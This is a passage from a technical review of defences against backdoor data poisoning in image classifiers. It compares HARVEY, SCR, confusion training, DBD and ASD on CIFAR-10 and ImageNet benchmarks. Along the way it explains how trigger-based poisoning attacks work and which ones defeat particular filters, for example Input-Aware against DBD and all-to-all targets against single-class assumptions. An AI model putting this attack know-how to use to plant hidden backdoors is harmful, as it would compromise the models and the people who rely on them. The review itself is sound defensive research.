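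Two refinements reduce the number of clean pictures flagged by mistake. The defender repeats the training in several rounds and discards the pictures with the highest losses after each, which raises the share of poison in the remaining data. A mixture model then identifies the classes that look like targets, and the defender flags pictures only in those classes. The clean pictures don't need human labels, because the first model can guess their classes well enough to choose a wrong class for each.

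With 2,000 clean pictures, confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned pictures in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. With only 250, it found as few as 84%, and the false positive rate reached 21%. Even on an unpoisoned training set, the method flagged 12.5% of the pictures. A small clean set represents the ordinary data less well, so the confusion batches erase less of what the model has learned from that data.

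The method scaled well to ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Against three attacks at a 1% poison rate, recall was at least 99.5% and the false positive rate was about 0.1%, giving a precision of roughly 91%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a larger and harder dataset is more difficult to memorise under confusion.

However, confusion training gave stable results on CIFAR-10 only with some networks. It worked reliably with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. In a later test, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026, *SCR*) also found that it performed much worse on some attacks. Using ResNet-18 and 300 clean pictures on CIFAR-10, it caught none of the poison from Adap-Blend, a version of Blend that also adds the trigger to some correctly labelled pictures to make the association less obvious. Qi and colleagues had reported 92.7% recall against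 Adap-Blend with 250 clean pictures. The two set-ups may differ in poison rate, tuning and other details, but such a large gap suggests that a defender can't assume the method will work on new data without adjustment.

### HARVEY and the deliberately backdoored model

HARVEY also looks for pictures that are easy for a backdoored model to classify, but it needs no clean data. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) argue that a defender can train a model to learn the backdoor more reliably than the ordinary task, since triggers tend to be simpler than animals or vehicles. Their four-stage method therefore trains a reference model to be as backdoored as possible and uses it to pick out the poisoned pictures.

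To make the initial split, the defender trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs, then flags the half of the training set with the lowest losses and trusts the other half. On CIFAR-10, the flagged half might contain nearly all 5,000 poisoned images along with 20,000 easy clean ones.

**Learning the backdoor.** The defender discards that model and trains a new reference model over 20 rounds. In each round, the model trains for ten epochs on the most suspicious pictures. If the loss on a picture falls below 0.01, a modified loss function pushes it back up, which limits overfitting to the clean pictures still in the group. The model then trains for one epoch to unlearn the trusted pictures whose labels it predicts correctly. The defender then divides the whole training set again and uses the lower-loss half of the new flagged subset in the next round. Each class keeps at least 1% of its original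 pictures, so that no class disappears from training.

By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also assigns real airplanes to "airplane". Most of the clean pictures in the target class therefore end up in the flagged subset. In the **meta-split**, the defender scores the flagged subset again with the reference model from the first round, which retains some of what it learned from ordinary pictures. Pictures with a high loss under this earlier model return to the trusted subset.

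**Final training.** By default, the defender trains a new model on the trusted subset with its labels and deletes the rest of the data. The tests also include a variant with semi-supervised final training.

HARVEY divides the data by reverse cross-entropy, which is C(1 − p) when the reference model gives a picture's label probability p. It flags a picture if this value is below C/2, which happens when p is greater than one half, whatever the value of C. The paper states a threshold of 4.6, but its constant implies that C is about 11.5, which would make C/2 about 5.75.

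The cut probably matters more than the choice of loss function. When Zhao and Wressnegger used ordinary cross-entropy instead, apparently with a threshold of 5.0, clean accuracy against WaNet fell from 93.6% to 84.1%. A cross-entropy of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, so this threshold would flag many clean pictures whose labels received very low probability from the reference model. That alone could explain the lost accuracy.

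Skipping the step that unlearns the trusted pictures lowered clean accuracy against WaNet to 80.9% and raised attack success from 1.2% to 8.1%. The reference model kept too much of its ordinary knowledge, which made the split less accurate.

### HARVEY's split compared with DBD and D-ST

Zhao and Wressnegger measured all three splits on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The attacks included Trojan, which uses a small patch whose pixels the attacker optimises. The poison rate was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class.

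| Attack | DBD recall | DBD residual poison | D-ST recall | D-ST residual poison | HARVEY recall | HARVEY residual poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.5% | 2.91% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 100.0% | 0.00% |
| Trojan | 55.6% | 8.88% | 99.5% | 0.05% | 99.8% | 0.02% |
| Blend | 41.9% | 11.61% | 98.6% | 0.44% | 100.0% | 0.00% |
| Label-consistent | 50.5% | 9.91% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 99.9% | 0.00% |
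| Input-Aware | 42.1% | 11.58% | 89.2% | 1.34% | 100.0% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 85.8% | 2.83% | 23.6% | 8.31% | 98.5% | 0.17% |
| Average | 60.2% | 7.95% | 85.2% | 1.69% | 99.7% | 0.03% |

Average precision was 12% for DBD, 40% for D-ST and 66% for HARVEY. DBD's precision is low partly because it always flags half of the training set, so with 5,000 poisoned pictures it cannot exceed 20%. Its recall is the more serious problem. Against Blend and Input-Aware, DBD's trusted half had a higher poison rate than the original training set, so random selection would have done better.

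HARVEY did worst against WaNet, where it missed about 73 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures. Its precision was 66%, so in a typical run it also flagged roughly 2,500 clean pictures, or 5% to 6% of the clean data. That loss is modest compared with the 22,000 clean pictures that DBD flagged.

The D-ST figures call for some caution because they don't match the split that Zhao and Wressnegger describe. The two write that they used the original 20% trusted subset and counted the uncertain pictures as flagged. That would put 40,000 pictures in the flagged subset and limit precision to 12.5%, yet they report precision as high as 89%. Together, the recall and precision figures imply that D-ST flagged between 8% and 68% of the data, depending on the attack. The low recall against WaNet may therefore be partly due to a cut different from the one described.

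HARVEY's advantage grew in harder settings. On CIFAR-10 with a much smaller network, D-ST's average recall fell to 39%, while HARVEY's stayed at 99.7%. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the smaller network's difficulty in learning the ordinary task, which HARVEY's reference model doesn't have to learn well. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DBD caught just 1.4% of the poisoned pictures on average, because it ranked nearly all of them in the half it trusted.

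HARVEY's designers made these comparisons and ran the competing methods themselves. Chen and colleagues also found that DBD failed against most attacks on CIFAR-10, but they too were comparing it with their own method.

Zhao and Wressnegger tried one attack designed to mislead HARVEY. The attacker makes many copies of a single clean picture, so that the reference model learns it as easily as the trigger. The copies drew more clean pictures into the flagged subset, and F1 scores ranged from 53% to 72%, compared with an average of 79% before. But the residual poison rate never rose above 0.51% and attack success stayed below 3%, so the harm to the defender was mainly the loss of clean data.

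A more basic risk is that the trigger may not be easy to learn. All six attacks in the table have a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. For example, the attacker relabels patched frogs as horses and patched horses as ships, so the model has to recognise the animal as well as the patch. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned this kind of backdoor more slowly than the ordinary task during the first ten epochs. Against such an attack, HARVEY's initial split could leave much of the poison in the trusted half.

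### What clean pictures cannot reconstruct

SCR (semantic counterfactual residualization) uses clean pictures as references and does not change the training procedure. Clean pictures in the same class can look very different. A small airplane against a cloudy sky, for example, may differ greatly from the average airplane without being suspicious. SCR therefore compares each picture with its own mixture of clean references.

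The defender trains an ordinary model on the suspect data and uses one of its later layers to represent every picture as a list of numbers, z. For a picture labelled "airplane", SCR looks for weights on the clean airplane references that minimise

‖z − Σ αⱼzⱼ‖²

where zⱼ is the representation of reference j. The weights αⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to one. SCR also adds an optional penalty on large weights. The part of z that the references cannot reproduce is the residual:

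r = z − Σ αⱼzⱼ

A good mixture of clean reference airplanes should reproduce an unusual but genuine airplane closely, leaving only a small residual. If a patched frog is labeled "airplane", no mixture of clean airplanes can reproduce the effect of the patch, so that effect remains in the residual.

A clean picture can also have a large residual, since 30 references cannot cover every kind of airplane. SCR therefore looks for many residuals that point in the same direction, as they would if the pictures shared a trigger. For each class, it fits a mixture of two groups of residuals, one centred on zero and one shifted by an unknown amount. It treats a class as suspicious if the size of its shift exceeds the median across classes by more than ten times the typical deviation from that median.

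Within a suspicious class, SCR scores each picture by how far its residual extends in the shared direction. To set the threshold, it reconstructs each clean reference from the others and measures how far the resulting residuals extend. In principle, only about 1% of clean pictures should exceed the threshold.

With 30 references per class and twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, SCR had an average recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 2.0%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, recall was 99.9% and 99.8%, with false positive rates of 0.4% and 0.2%. Most of the poison rates were 1% or 5%, and each figure is the mean of ten runs. On the unpoisoned datasets, SCR found no suspicious classes and flagged nothing.

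Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 recall / false positives | CIFAR-100 recall / false positives | Tiny ImageNet recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Average of all references | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
| Residual size, not direction | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
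| No search for suspicious classes | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

The last row shows how much SCR depends on first finding the right class. When SCR searches a clean class for a shared direction, it finds one that fits the data by chance and flags many pictures along it. The same effect probably occurs inside the attacked class. A false positive rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 is about 950 clean pictures, all of them in suspicious classes because SCR can flag pictures only there. If the target class is the only suspicious class, it loses roughly a fifth of its clean pictures, far more than the nominal 1%.

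The worst case on CIFAR-10 was TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on pictures from a chosen source class. SCR caught 99.8% of the poisoned pictures, but its false positive rate was 5.9%, or about 2,900 clean pictures. If all of these were in the target class, SCR flagged more than half of that class's clean pictures.

After deleting the flagged images and retraining on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 93.0% accuracy on the target class, averaged over the attacks. Deleting exactly the poisoned images gave 95.3%. This difference is easy to miss in the overall accuracy, which was 94.6% and 94.9% respectively.

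The search for a suspicious class also assumes that there is only one target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class could show a similar shift, so none would stand out from the median. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

### Three other detectors

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues) presents Telltale, which records how each image's loss fluctuates once training has nearly converged, converts that record into frequencies and clusters the results. Telltale needs no clean images, and across the paper's tests it caught at least 95.5% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%.

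FLARE gathers unusually high or low activations from every hidden layer and uses them to divide the training set into two clusters. It flags the more stable cluster, because a shared trigger should make poisoned images form a compact group. It needs no clean images either, but its average recall in Yang and colleagues' tests was 41% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on Tiny ImageNet.

PIPD (progressive isolation of poisoned data) builds its flagged subset over several rounds instead of choosing it once, to flag fewer clean pictures.

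### Fixed and adaptive cuts

DBD and D-ST use fixed cuts, which put a set share of the pictures in each subset. A fixed cut is easy to apply, but it does not adjust to the amount of poison in the data. The upper limit on DBD's precision, for instance, falls from 20% to 2% at a poison rate of 1%. On a clean dataset, DBD still removes the labels from 25,000 correctly labelled pictures.

Small flagged subsets have the opposite problem. D-ST flags only 5% of the data, so it cannot catch all the poison when 10% of the data is poisoned. When 0.1% is poisoned, it must flag at least 49 clean pictures for every poisoned one. Much of the missed poison falls into the large uncertain group rather than the trusted subset, but the wrongly flagged clean pictures can hurt the model if the defender unlearns the flagged subset. When Chen and colleagues raised D-BR's flagged share to as much as 20%, clean accuracy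 fell, probably because the model was unlearning clean pictures. When they raised the trusted share to 80%, poison entered the trusted subset and attack success rose.

HARVEY, confusion training and SCR use adaptive cuts, so the size of the flagged subset depends on the data. This helps most when the data contains no poison. Confusion training with 2,000 clean images flagged 2.2% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. HARVEY reached 93.8% accuracy on the same data, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training, so it can't have removed much useful data. Adaptive methods still have fixed settings, such as HARVEY's initial even split and SCR's limit of ten deviations, and a new dataset may need different ones.

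| Method | Clean pictures needed | Training needed to make the split | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation sensitivity | None | One model for a few epochs | The 5% of pictures whose representations move most |
| Confusion training | 2,000 by default | One ordinary model, then repeated rounds of confusion training | Pictures whose labels the confused model still predicts |
| HARVEY | None | One model for 20 epochs, then a reference model over 20 rounds | Pictures whose labels get more than half the probability |
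| SCR | 30 per class | One ordinary model | Pictures with an unusually large shared residual |

HARVEY's extra models take fairly little time to train. On CIFAR-10, the whole defence took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, 1.76 for D-ST and 19.25 for DBD.

The need for clean images can be a greater obstacle. SCR uses 30 reference images per class, which means 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Someone has to collect and check them, and a poisoned image among them could hide the trigger that SCR is meant to find. CLIP-guided splitting avoids this work but requires the defender to trust an outside model.

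A defender who has no clean data and probably faces a single target class has good reason to try HARVEY first, because its residual poison rate is low. If the defender has a reliable clean set, the evidence at low poison rates is stronger for SCR. Both methods tend to wrongly flag clean pictures from the target class, whereas small-loss methods mostly flag hard examples. Deleting the wrongly flagged target-class pictures may make the model worse at recognising that class, such as airplanes, even when its overall accuracy barely changes.

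## Training with labels on the trusted subset and without labels on the flagged one

DivideMix trains on its trusted pictures with their labels and on its flagged pictures without them. DBD (2022) and ASD (2023) do the same with splits designed for poisoned data. Both minimise a loss of the form

L = Σ ℓₛ(x, y) + λ Σ ℓᵤ(x)

The first sum covers the trusted subset and compares the model's prediction with the given label y. The second covers the flagged subset and doesn't use y. The model guesses a label for each flagged picture, and ℓᵤ measures how far its prediction on an altered version is from that guess. The weight λ, which is 15 in ASD, balances the two sums. Both defences use MixMatch for this step by default, so they differ mainly in how they decide which labels to trust.

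### What a flagged picture still teaches

In the running example, 5,000 patched pictures have the label "airplane". Suppose the defender flags all of them and the model has not learned the trigger. The model will guess "frog" for most patched frogs and "truck" for most patched trucks. Training on these guesses still improves its recognition of frogs and trucks. The patch now appears alongside nine labels, so it no longer helps predict any of them. In DBD, as Zhao and Wressnegger describe it, the labelled part of the training raises clean accuracy and the unlabelled part helps erase the backdoor.

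This training depends on the guessed labels being right. If some poisoned images remain in the trusted subset and the model has partly learned the trigger, it might assign a patched frog 60% "airplane" and 40% "frog". MixMatch's sharpening changes these to 69% and 31%, and training on that guess strengthens the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. All three versions in the table use the same filter. To weaken any trigger the filter missed, they also blend the part of each trusted picture that the network responds to most strongly with the same part of another picture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

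| Attack | Trusted subset only | Flagged subset added without labels | Flagged subset added with corrected guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3% / 0.4% | 93.9% / 1.2% | 94.1% / 1.0% |
| Blend | 92.7% / 1.4% | 94.6% / 1.5% | 94.5% / 0.7% |
| WaNet | 91.6% / 25.2% | 93.3% / 1.2% | 93.5% / 0.6% |
| Input-Aware | 93.1% / 50.0% | 94.3% / 28.8% | 94.6% / 1.4% |
| Label-consistent | 93.1% / 2.1% | 94.4% / 3.3% | 94.0% / 1.1% |

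Adding the flagged pictures raised clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points against every attack. It also nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the network guessing the true classes of the poisoned pictures. But Input-Aware still succeeded 28.8% of the time, and attack success rose slightly for the other three. Zhu and colleagues attribute these increases to the feedback described above, in which a network with some of the backdoor left gave a few poisoned pictures the target label again. The increases are about a point or less and could be chance, but the Input-Aware result is too large to dismiss. For the last column, they used a second, deliberately backdoored network to correct the guesses, and attack success fell to 1.4%.

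### DBD: features before labels

Huang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same poisoned pictures with and without labels. For both a patch attack and a label-consistent attack, the poisoned pictures formed a separate cluster in the networks trained with labels, but lay among pictures of their true class in the networks trained without them. A network trained without labels therefore represents a picture of a frog with the attacker's patch much like any other picture of a frog, and DBD bases its split on such a network.

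DBD first removes every label and trains the feature extractor (the whole network except its final layer) for 1,000 epochs with a self-supervised method called SimCLR. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring it. It then trains the network to represent these two copies alike and copies of different pictures differently. A crop can cut off a patch in the corner, so the patch is an unreliable way to match the copies.

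DBD then freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final layer, for ten epochs, on all the pictures with their given labels. At a 5% poison rate, the training data include about 4,700 ordinary frogs labeled "frog" and about 280 patched frogs labeled "airplane". If the features don't distinguish the two groups, the layer can only learn the majority label, so the patched frogs end up with a high loss and the small-loss rule works again.

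This stage uses symmetric cross-entropy as its loss. For a fixed model, this loss ranks pictures in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, but here it is also used to train the layer, which can change the ranking. Huang and colleagues found that it widened the gap between the losses of clean and poisoned pictures.

In the last stage, DBD keeps the labels on the half of the pictures with the lowest losses, removes them from the other half and trains the whole network on both with MixMatch. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was between 89.7% and 92.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy was at most half a percentage point below that of an undefended network. The poison rate was 5% for most attacks, and DBD still blocked the backdoors at 20%.

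They also tested incomplete versions of DBD:

| Version | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% / 100% | 94.1% / 98.3% | 94.8% / 99.2% | 94.3% / 98.6% |
| DBD with features learned from labels | 93.7% / 100% | 93.5% / 99.9% | 90.7% / 98.5% | 81.9% / 98.4% |
| First two stages, ordinary cross-entropy | 82.3% / 5.2% | 81.9% / 12.2% | 82.1% / 5.9% | 80.3% / 9.5% |
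| First two stages, symmetric cross-entropy | 82.3% / 5.1% | 82.3% / 6.2% | 81.8% / 5.4% | 81.2% / 7.1% |
| The same, then final layer retrained on the trusted half | 78.9% / 4.0% | 78.8% / 3.7% | 77.4% / 1.4% | 78.5% / 5.9% |
| Full DBD | 92.4% / 1.0% | 92.2% / 1.7% | 91.5% / 0.3% | 91.2% / 0.4% |

The version in the second row also removed the labels from half of the data and finished with MixMatch, but its features came from ordinary training on the poisoned labels. Every attack against it succeeded at least 98% of the time. Removing labels doesn't protect the model if the split leaves the poisoned pictures in the trusted half.

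Accuracy rises by 13 to 14 points between the last two rows, but the table doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the flagged pictures. Full DBD adds the flagged half and also trains the whole network, while the version above it adjusts only the final layer. Zhu and colleagues' smaller gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points is better evidence of whether the flagged half is worth using.

### How the middle stage can plant the backdoor

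The second stage of DBD trains the final layer on every false label in the data. Gao and colleagues blame this stage for DBD's failure against Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, found the same failure across five runs, with an average attack success rate of 99.8%.

The frozen self-supervised features must retain some trace of the Input-Aware trigger, because no final layer could tell patched frogs from unpatched ones if their features were identical. The layer can then lower its loss by raising the score for "airplane" whenever the trace is present. The poisoned pictures end up with low losses and enter the trusted half, where the last stage trains on their false labels. Liu's tests, described earlier, had already shown a final layer recovering a backdoor from features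 learned without labels.

Gao and colleagues report that the "split rate" of poisoned pictures in the trusted subset peaked at 9.2% for DBD against this attack. This could mean that 9.2% of the pictures in the trusted half were poisoned, which would be 2,300 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures, or that 9.2% of the poisoned pictures entered that half, which would be 230. Either number could explain the failure, since Li and colleagues had found that 50 or 100 poisoned pictures were enough for the Input-Aware attack to succeed.

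A variant of the same attack supports this explanation. When Gao and colleagues kept the Input-Aware trigger but gave every class its own target, DBD reduced attack success to 0.2%. This is probably because a single layer can easily add a fixed amount to the "airplane" score when it detects a trigger, but it can't turn frogs into horses and horses into ships at the same time if the trigger changes every picture's features in roughly the same way. DBD's middle stage is therefore most dangerous when the attack has a single target class, as most attacks in these tests do.

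### ASD: starting from 100 trusted pictures

ASD never trains its main model on all the given labels. It starts from its seed samples, ten clean pictures per class, and rebuilds the trusted subset at every epoch. Everything outside that subset goes into the flagged subset without labels. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the trusted subset has these sizes:

| Epochs | How ASD chooses the trusted subset | Size | Share of the training set |
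|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Seeds only | 100 | 0.2% |
| 5–9 | Seeds and the 10 lowest-loss pictures in each class | 200 | 0.4% |
| 55–59 | Seeds and the 110 lowest-loss pictures in each class | 1,200 | 2.4% |
| 60–89 | The half of all pictures with the lowest losses | 25,000 | 50% |
| 90–119 | The half of all pictures whose loss falls least in a trial epoch | 25,000 | 50% |

Between the second and third rows, ASD adds ten pictures per class every five epochs. The counts assume that it doesn't select a seed again.

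The small-loss rule works in this setting because the model has trained on very few labels, nearly all of them correct, and so hasn't learned the trigger. The trusted subset must grow slowly at first. When Gao and colleagues enlarged it faster, accuracy rose sooner, but many poisoned pictures got in and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

During the first 60 epochs, ASD selects the same number of pictures from each class. Without this rule, the easiest classes would fill the small trusted subset, and accuracy collapsed in a test of ASD without it. From epoch 60 onwards, ASD drops the rule because a quota for each class would then admit poisoned pictures. Suppose an attacker poisons 20% of CIFAR-10 by labeling 10,000 pictures from other classes "airplane". Only 5,000 of the 15,000 pictures with that label would be real airplanes, so trusting half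 of every class would admit at least 2,500 poisoned pictures. In Gao and colleagues' test at that poison rate, the BadNets attack succeeded against the version of ASD that kept the quota.

### The meta-split

By epoch 90, the model classifies most clean pictures well, and most poisoned pictures have high losses. Some clean pictures also have high losses, so splitting the data by loss puts them in the flagged subset. The model then trains on its own predicted labels for these clean pictures, which are the ones it is most likely to misclassify.

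The meta-split uses the speed at which a model learns poison to tell the two groups apart. At each epoch, ASD makes a copy of the current model and trains it for one epoch on the whole training set with the labels as given. It then scores each picture by how far its loss fell:

score = (loss under the current model) − (loss under the copy)

The half with the lowest scores becomes the trusted subset. ASD discards the copy, so the main model never trains on the full set of labels. HARVEY has a step with the same name that works differently.

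An invented example shows why this helps. It uses ordinary cross-entropy for simplicity, although ASD measures the fall with symmetric cross-entropy.

| Picture | Given label | Probability before and after the trial epoch | Loss before and after | Fall in loss | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with the patch | airplane | 0.01 → 0.95 | 4.61 → 0.05 | 4.55 | flagged |
| Frog almost hidden by leaves | frog | 0.01 → 0.02 | 4.61 → 3.91 | 0.69 | trusted |
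| Clear picture of a frog | frog | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.01 | trusted |

The first two pictures start with the same loss, so no threshold on the loss could separate them. The copy quickly learns to connect the patch with "airplane", because thousands of pictures pair the two. It has no such repeated pattern to help it recognize the hidden frog. In Gao and colleagues' measurements on BadNets, the losses of the poisoned pictures fell to about zero within one epoch, while those of the hard clean pictures fell much more slowly.

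The paper describes the meta-split as adding hard examples to the trusted subset, but in its algorithm ASD empties that subset and chooses all 25,000 pictures again, so the members change but the size doesn't. At a 5% poison rate there are 47,500 clean pictures, so at least 22,500 of the 25,000 flagged pictures are clean even at the end. ASD still loses little accuracy because it continues to learn from these pictures without their labels.

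The copy has to learn the trigger during the trial epoch without also learning the hard examples. Training the copy for several epochs lowered clean accuracy because the losses on the hard examples also fell, so ASD left them out of the trusted subset. A low learning rate also lowered accuracy, because more easy pictures entered the trusted subset in place of hard ones. At a 1% poison rate, updating every layer of the copy reduced the difference between poisoned and clean pictures, and enough poisoned pictures entered the trusted subset to create a backdoor.

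The paper gives two versions of the default settings. One uses the Adam optimiser and updates the last three layers, while the other uses stochastic gradient descent and updates half of the feature extractor plus the final layer. Anyone repeating the work should check the settings in Gao and colleagues' published code, which is based mainly on DBD's.

### ASD's results on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues compared ASD with DBD on six attacks, including Refool, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger. The label-consistent attack altered 25% of the target class, and the others altered 5% of the training set.

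| Attack | No defence | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.9% / 100% | 92.3% / 0.8% | 93.4% / 1.2% |
| Blend | 94.1% / 98.3% | 91.7% / 0.7% | 93.7% / 1.6% |
| WaNet | 93.6% / 99.9% | 91.4% / 0.0% | 93.1% / 1.7% |
| Input-Aware | 94.2% / 100% | 91.6% / 100% | 93.2% / 1.3% |
| Label-consistent | 94.4% / 99.9% | 90.6% / 0.1% | 93.1% / 0.9% |
| Refool | 93.8% / 98.2% | 91.5% / 0.5% | 93.5% / 0.0% |
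| Average | 94.2% / 99.4% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |

DBD failed completely against one of the six attacks, which accounts for nearly all of its 17.0% average attack success. Against the other five, its average was 0.4%, slightly better than ASD's 1.1%. ASD had no such failure and was 1.8 points more accurate, but it also had 100 clean pictures that DBD did not, and its designers ran the comparison.

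On a subset of ImageNet with 30 classes, ASD averaged 82.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the undefended networks. The undefended networks didn't use MixMatch, which also alters and blends the training pictures. That alone might explain the gain, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that flagged pictures are more useful without their labels. Training a network with MixMatch on clean data would have shown how much of the difference came from the defence.

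At poison rates from 1% to 20%, ASD also kept the success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet at or below 3.9% and accuracy above 92%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ASD reached 93.8% accuracy. Against the all-to-all version of Input-Aware, attack success was 3.6%, with 91.7% accuracy.

Against BadNets, Blend and WaNet at a 20% poison rate, the complete ASD reached between 93.2% and 93.8% clean accuracy. Removing the meta-split reduced this to about 80%. Much of the drop probably comes from having fewer hard examples in the trusted subset. Gao and colleagues counted the 5,000 clean pictures with the highest losses as hard, and ASD's trusted subset contained many more of them than DBD's, with a similarly small number of poisoned pictures. The meta-split also shortened DBD's last stage from 190 epochs to 25, with accuracy still above 91% and attack success below 4%.

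The choice of semi-supervised method mattered less. UDA predicts a label from a lightly altered picture and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered version. ReMixMatch adds heavy alterations to MixMatch and also trains the network to predict a picture's rotation. The table shows results averaged over the BadNets, Blend, WaNet and label-consistent attacks.

| Method inside ASD | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
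|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 93.3% | 1.4% |
| UDA | 92.3% | 2.2% |
| ReMixMatch | 91.5% | 0.6% |

The small differences suggest that ASD's protection comes mostly from the split. But all three methods rely on altered pictures and guessed labels, and the alterations may damage the triggers, so the result may not hold for every semi-supervised method.

### How much ASD depends on its seeds

ASD needs only 100 clean seed pictures, but it becomes less reliable with fewer. With 50 seeds, Blend succeeded 10.4% of the time and WaNet 6.2%. With ten seeds, one per class, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. BadNets failed completely with ten seeds, but clean accuracy was only 80.6%. The choice of pictures seems to matter less than the number. Over five random draws of 100 seeds, average attack success was between 1.5% and 2.2% for the four attacks tested.

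Gao and colleagues also tried ASD without any clean images from CIFAR-10. They used 100 images from ImageNet as the labelled set, treated all of CIFAR-10 as unlabelled and trained for ten epochs. They then froze the feature extractor and trained the final layer for one epoch on the poisoned labels. This model was only about 52% accurate, but ASD starting from it reached more than 92% accuracy, with an attack success rate of at most 3.5%.

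Like DBD, this version trains a final layer on all the poisoned labels, which is the riskiest part of DBD, although it does so for one epoch instead of ten. The reported tests cover BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, but not Input-Aware, which defeated DBD through this step. The tests therefore don't show that the version without CIFAR-10 seeds is as safe as the original.

### Poison that doesn't need a false label

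Both defences assume that the label is the dangerous part of a poisoned picture, but in a clean-label attack the label is correct and the model is likely to guess it again. Huang et al. and Gao et al. still report success rates below 1% for the label-consistent attack, possibly because it distorts the poisoned airplane pictures to make them hard to recognise. The distortion raises their losses, which helps keep them out of the trusted subset, and the model may not guess "airplane" for them either. An attack without such distortions would be a harder test. The result may also depend on the amount of poison, as Zhu et al. found that a label-consistent attack succeeded 91% of the time against DBD when the poison rate was 10% instead of 2.5%.

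An attacker can also target semi-supervised learning directly. Huang and colleagues did not consider one known attack of this kind when they published DBD because it required control over the training process, but later attacks require only the ability to poison some of the data. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) reports that poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data can manipulate up to 90% of a semi-supervised model's test outputs. The paper attributes these attacks to a learned association between the trigger and the target class, which DBD and ASD try to prevent by removing labels. Its countermeasures include blurring the pictures with a Gaussian filter. These attacks target ordinary semi-supervised training, so their success rates don't carry over directly to DBD or ASD, but they show that an unlabelled picture can still be harmful.

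### Seed-free successors

Many defences still require clean seeds, and Yang and colleagues describe a small labelled clean set as a usual assumption in earlier work. Several newer defences try to match ASD without one.

In *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025) replace the seeds with two ways of splitting the data. The first uses the meaning of each picture. It relies on open-set recognition, in which a model learns to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes it knows. A patched frog labeled "airplane" should stand out because its content doesn't fit the class. The second split uses loss statistics from what they call an altruistic model. The paper's plain-language summary describes this as how difficult each example is to learn. The method also uses the target label, which is easier to obtain than clean pictures, and tries to recover hard clean examples,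 as ASD does.

Shen and colleagues report that their method beats existing defences by more than 20% in average Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). Zhao and Wressnegger give the formula for this score:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. ASD's CIFAR-10 averages correspond to about 99% and DBD's to about 90%, so no method could beat either by 20 points on Gao and colleagues' results. The reported gain must come from defences, attacks or settings where the older methods did much worse. It suggests that the method avoids outright failures rather than that it improves on ASD at its best.

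Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* that some poisoned pictures closely resemble the clean data, so defences that assume poisoned pictures look like outliers can fail. A patched airplane in a clean-label attack is a plausible example. Its content fits its label, so a split based on open-set recognition could miss it.

Other successors use a different signal to identify poisoned data. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) reports that poisoned pictures are more robust to perturbation than clean ones, and trains on poisoned data without a clean set. This can be consistent with the transformation-sensitivity score described earlier, in which poisoned pictures react more strongly, because rotating a picture moves the patch out of its corner while a milder change may leave it working. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated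 Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists later training-time defences, including ASD, PIPD and MCCI, a 2025 method that uses causal modelling to separate triggers from true classes.

The most direct challenge to this whole approach is a defence that makes no use of the flagged subset in its final training. In their 2026 paper, Zhao and Wressnegger select a little over half of the training set and train a new model on that part alone. Their score is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty:

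H(x) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The method rescales this value to between 0 and 1 at each epoch and averages it over 40 epochs. A model becomes confident about a patched frog early and stays confident, so the picture's average is low. Hard clean examples have a high average, and the method keeps them. During selection, the method also trains the model towards softer labels on the pictures it is uncertain about. This makes the model less confident about them and widens the gap between their averages and those of the patched pictures.

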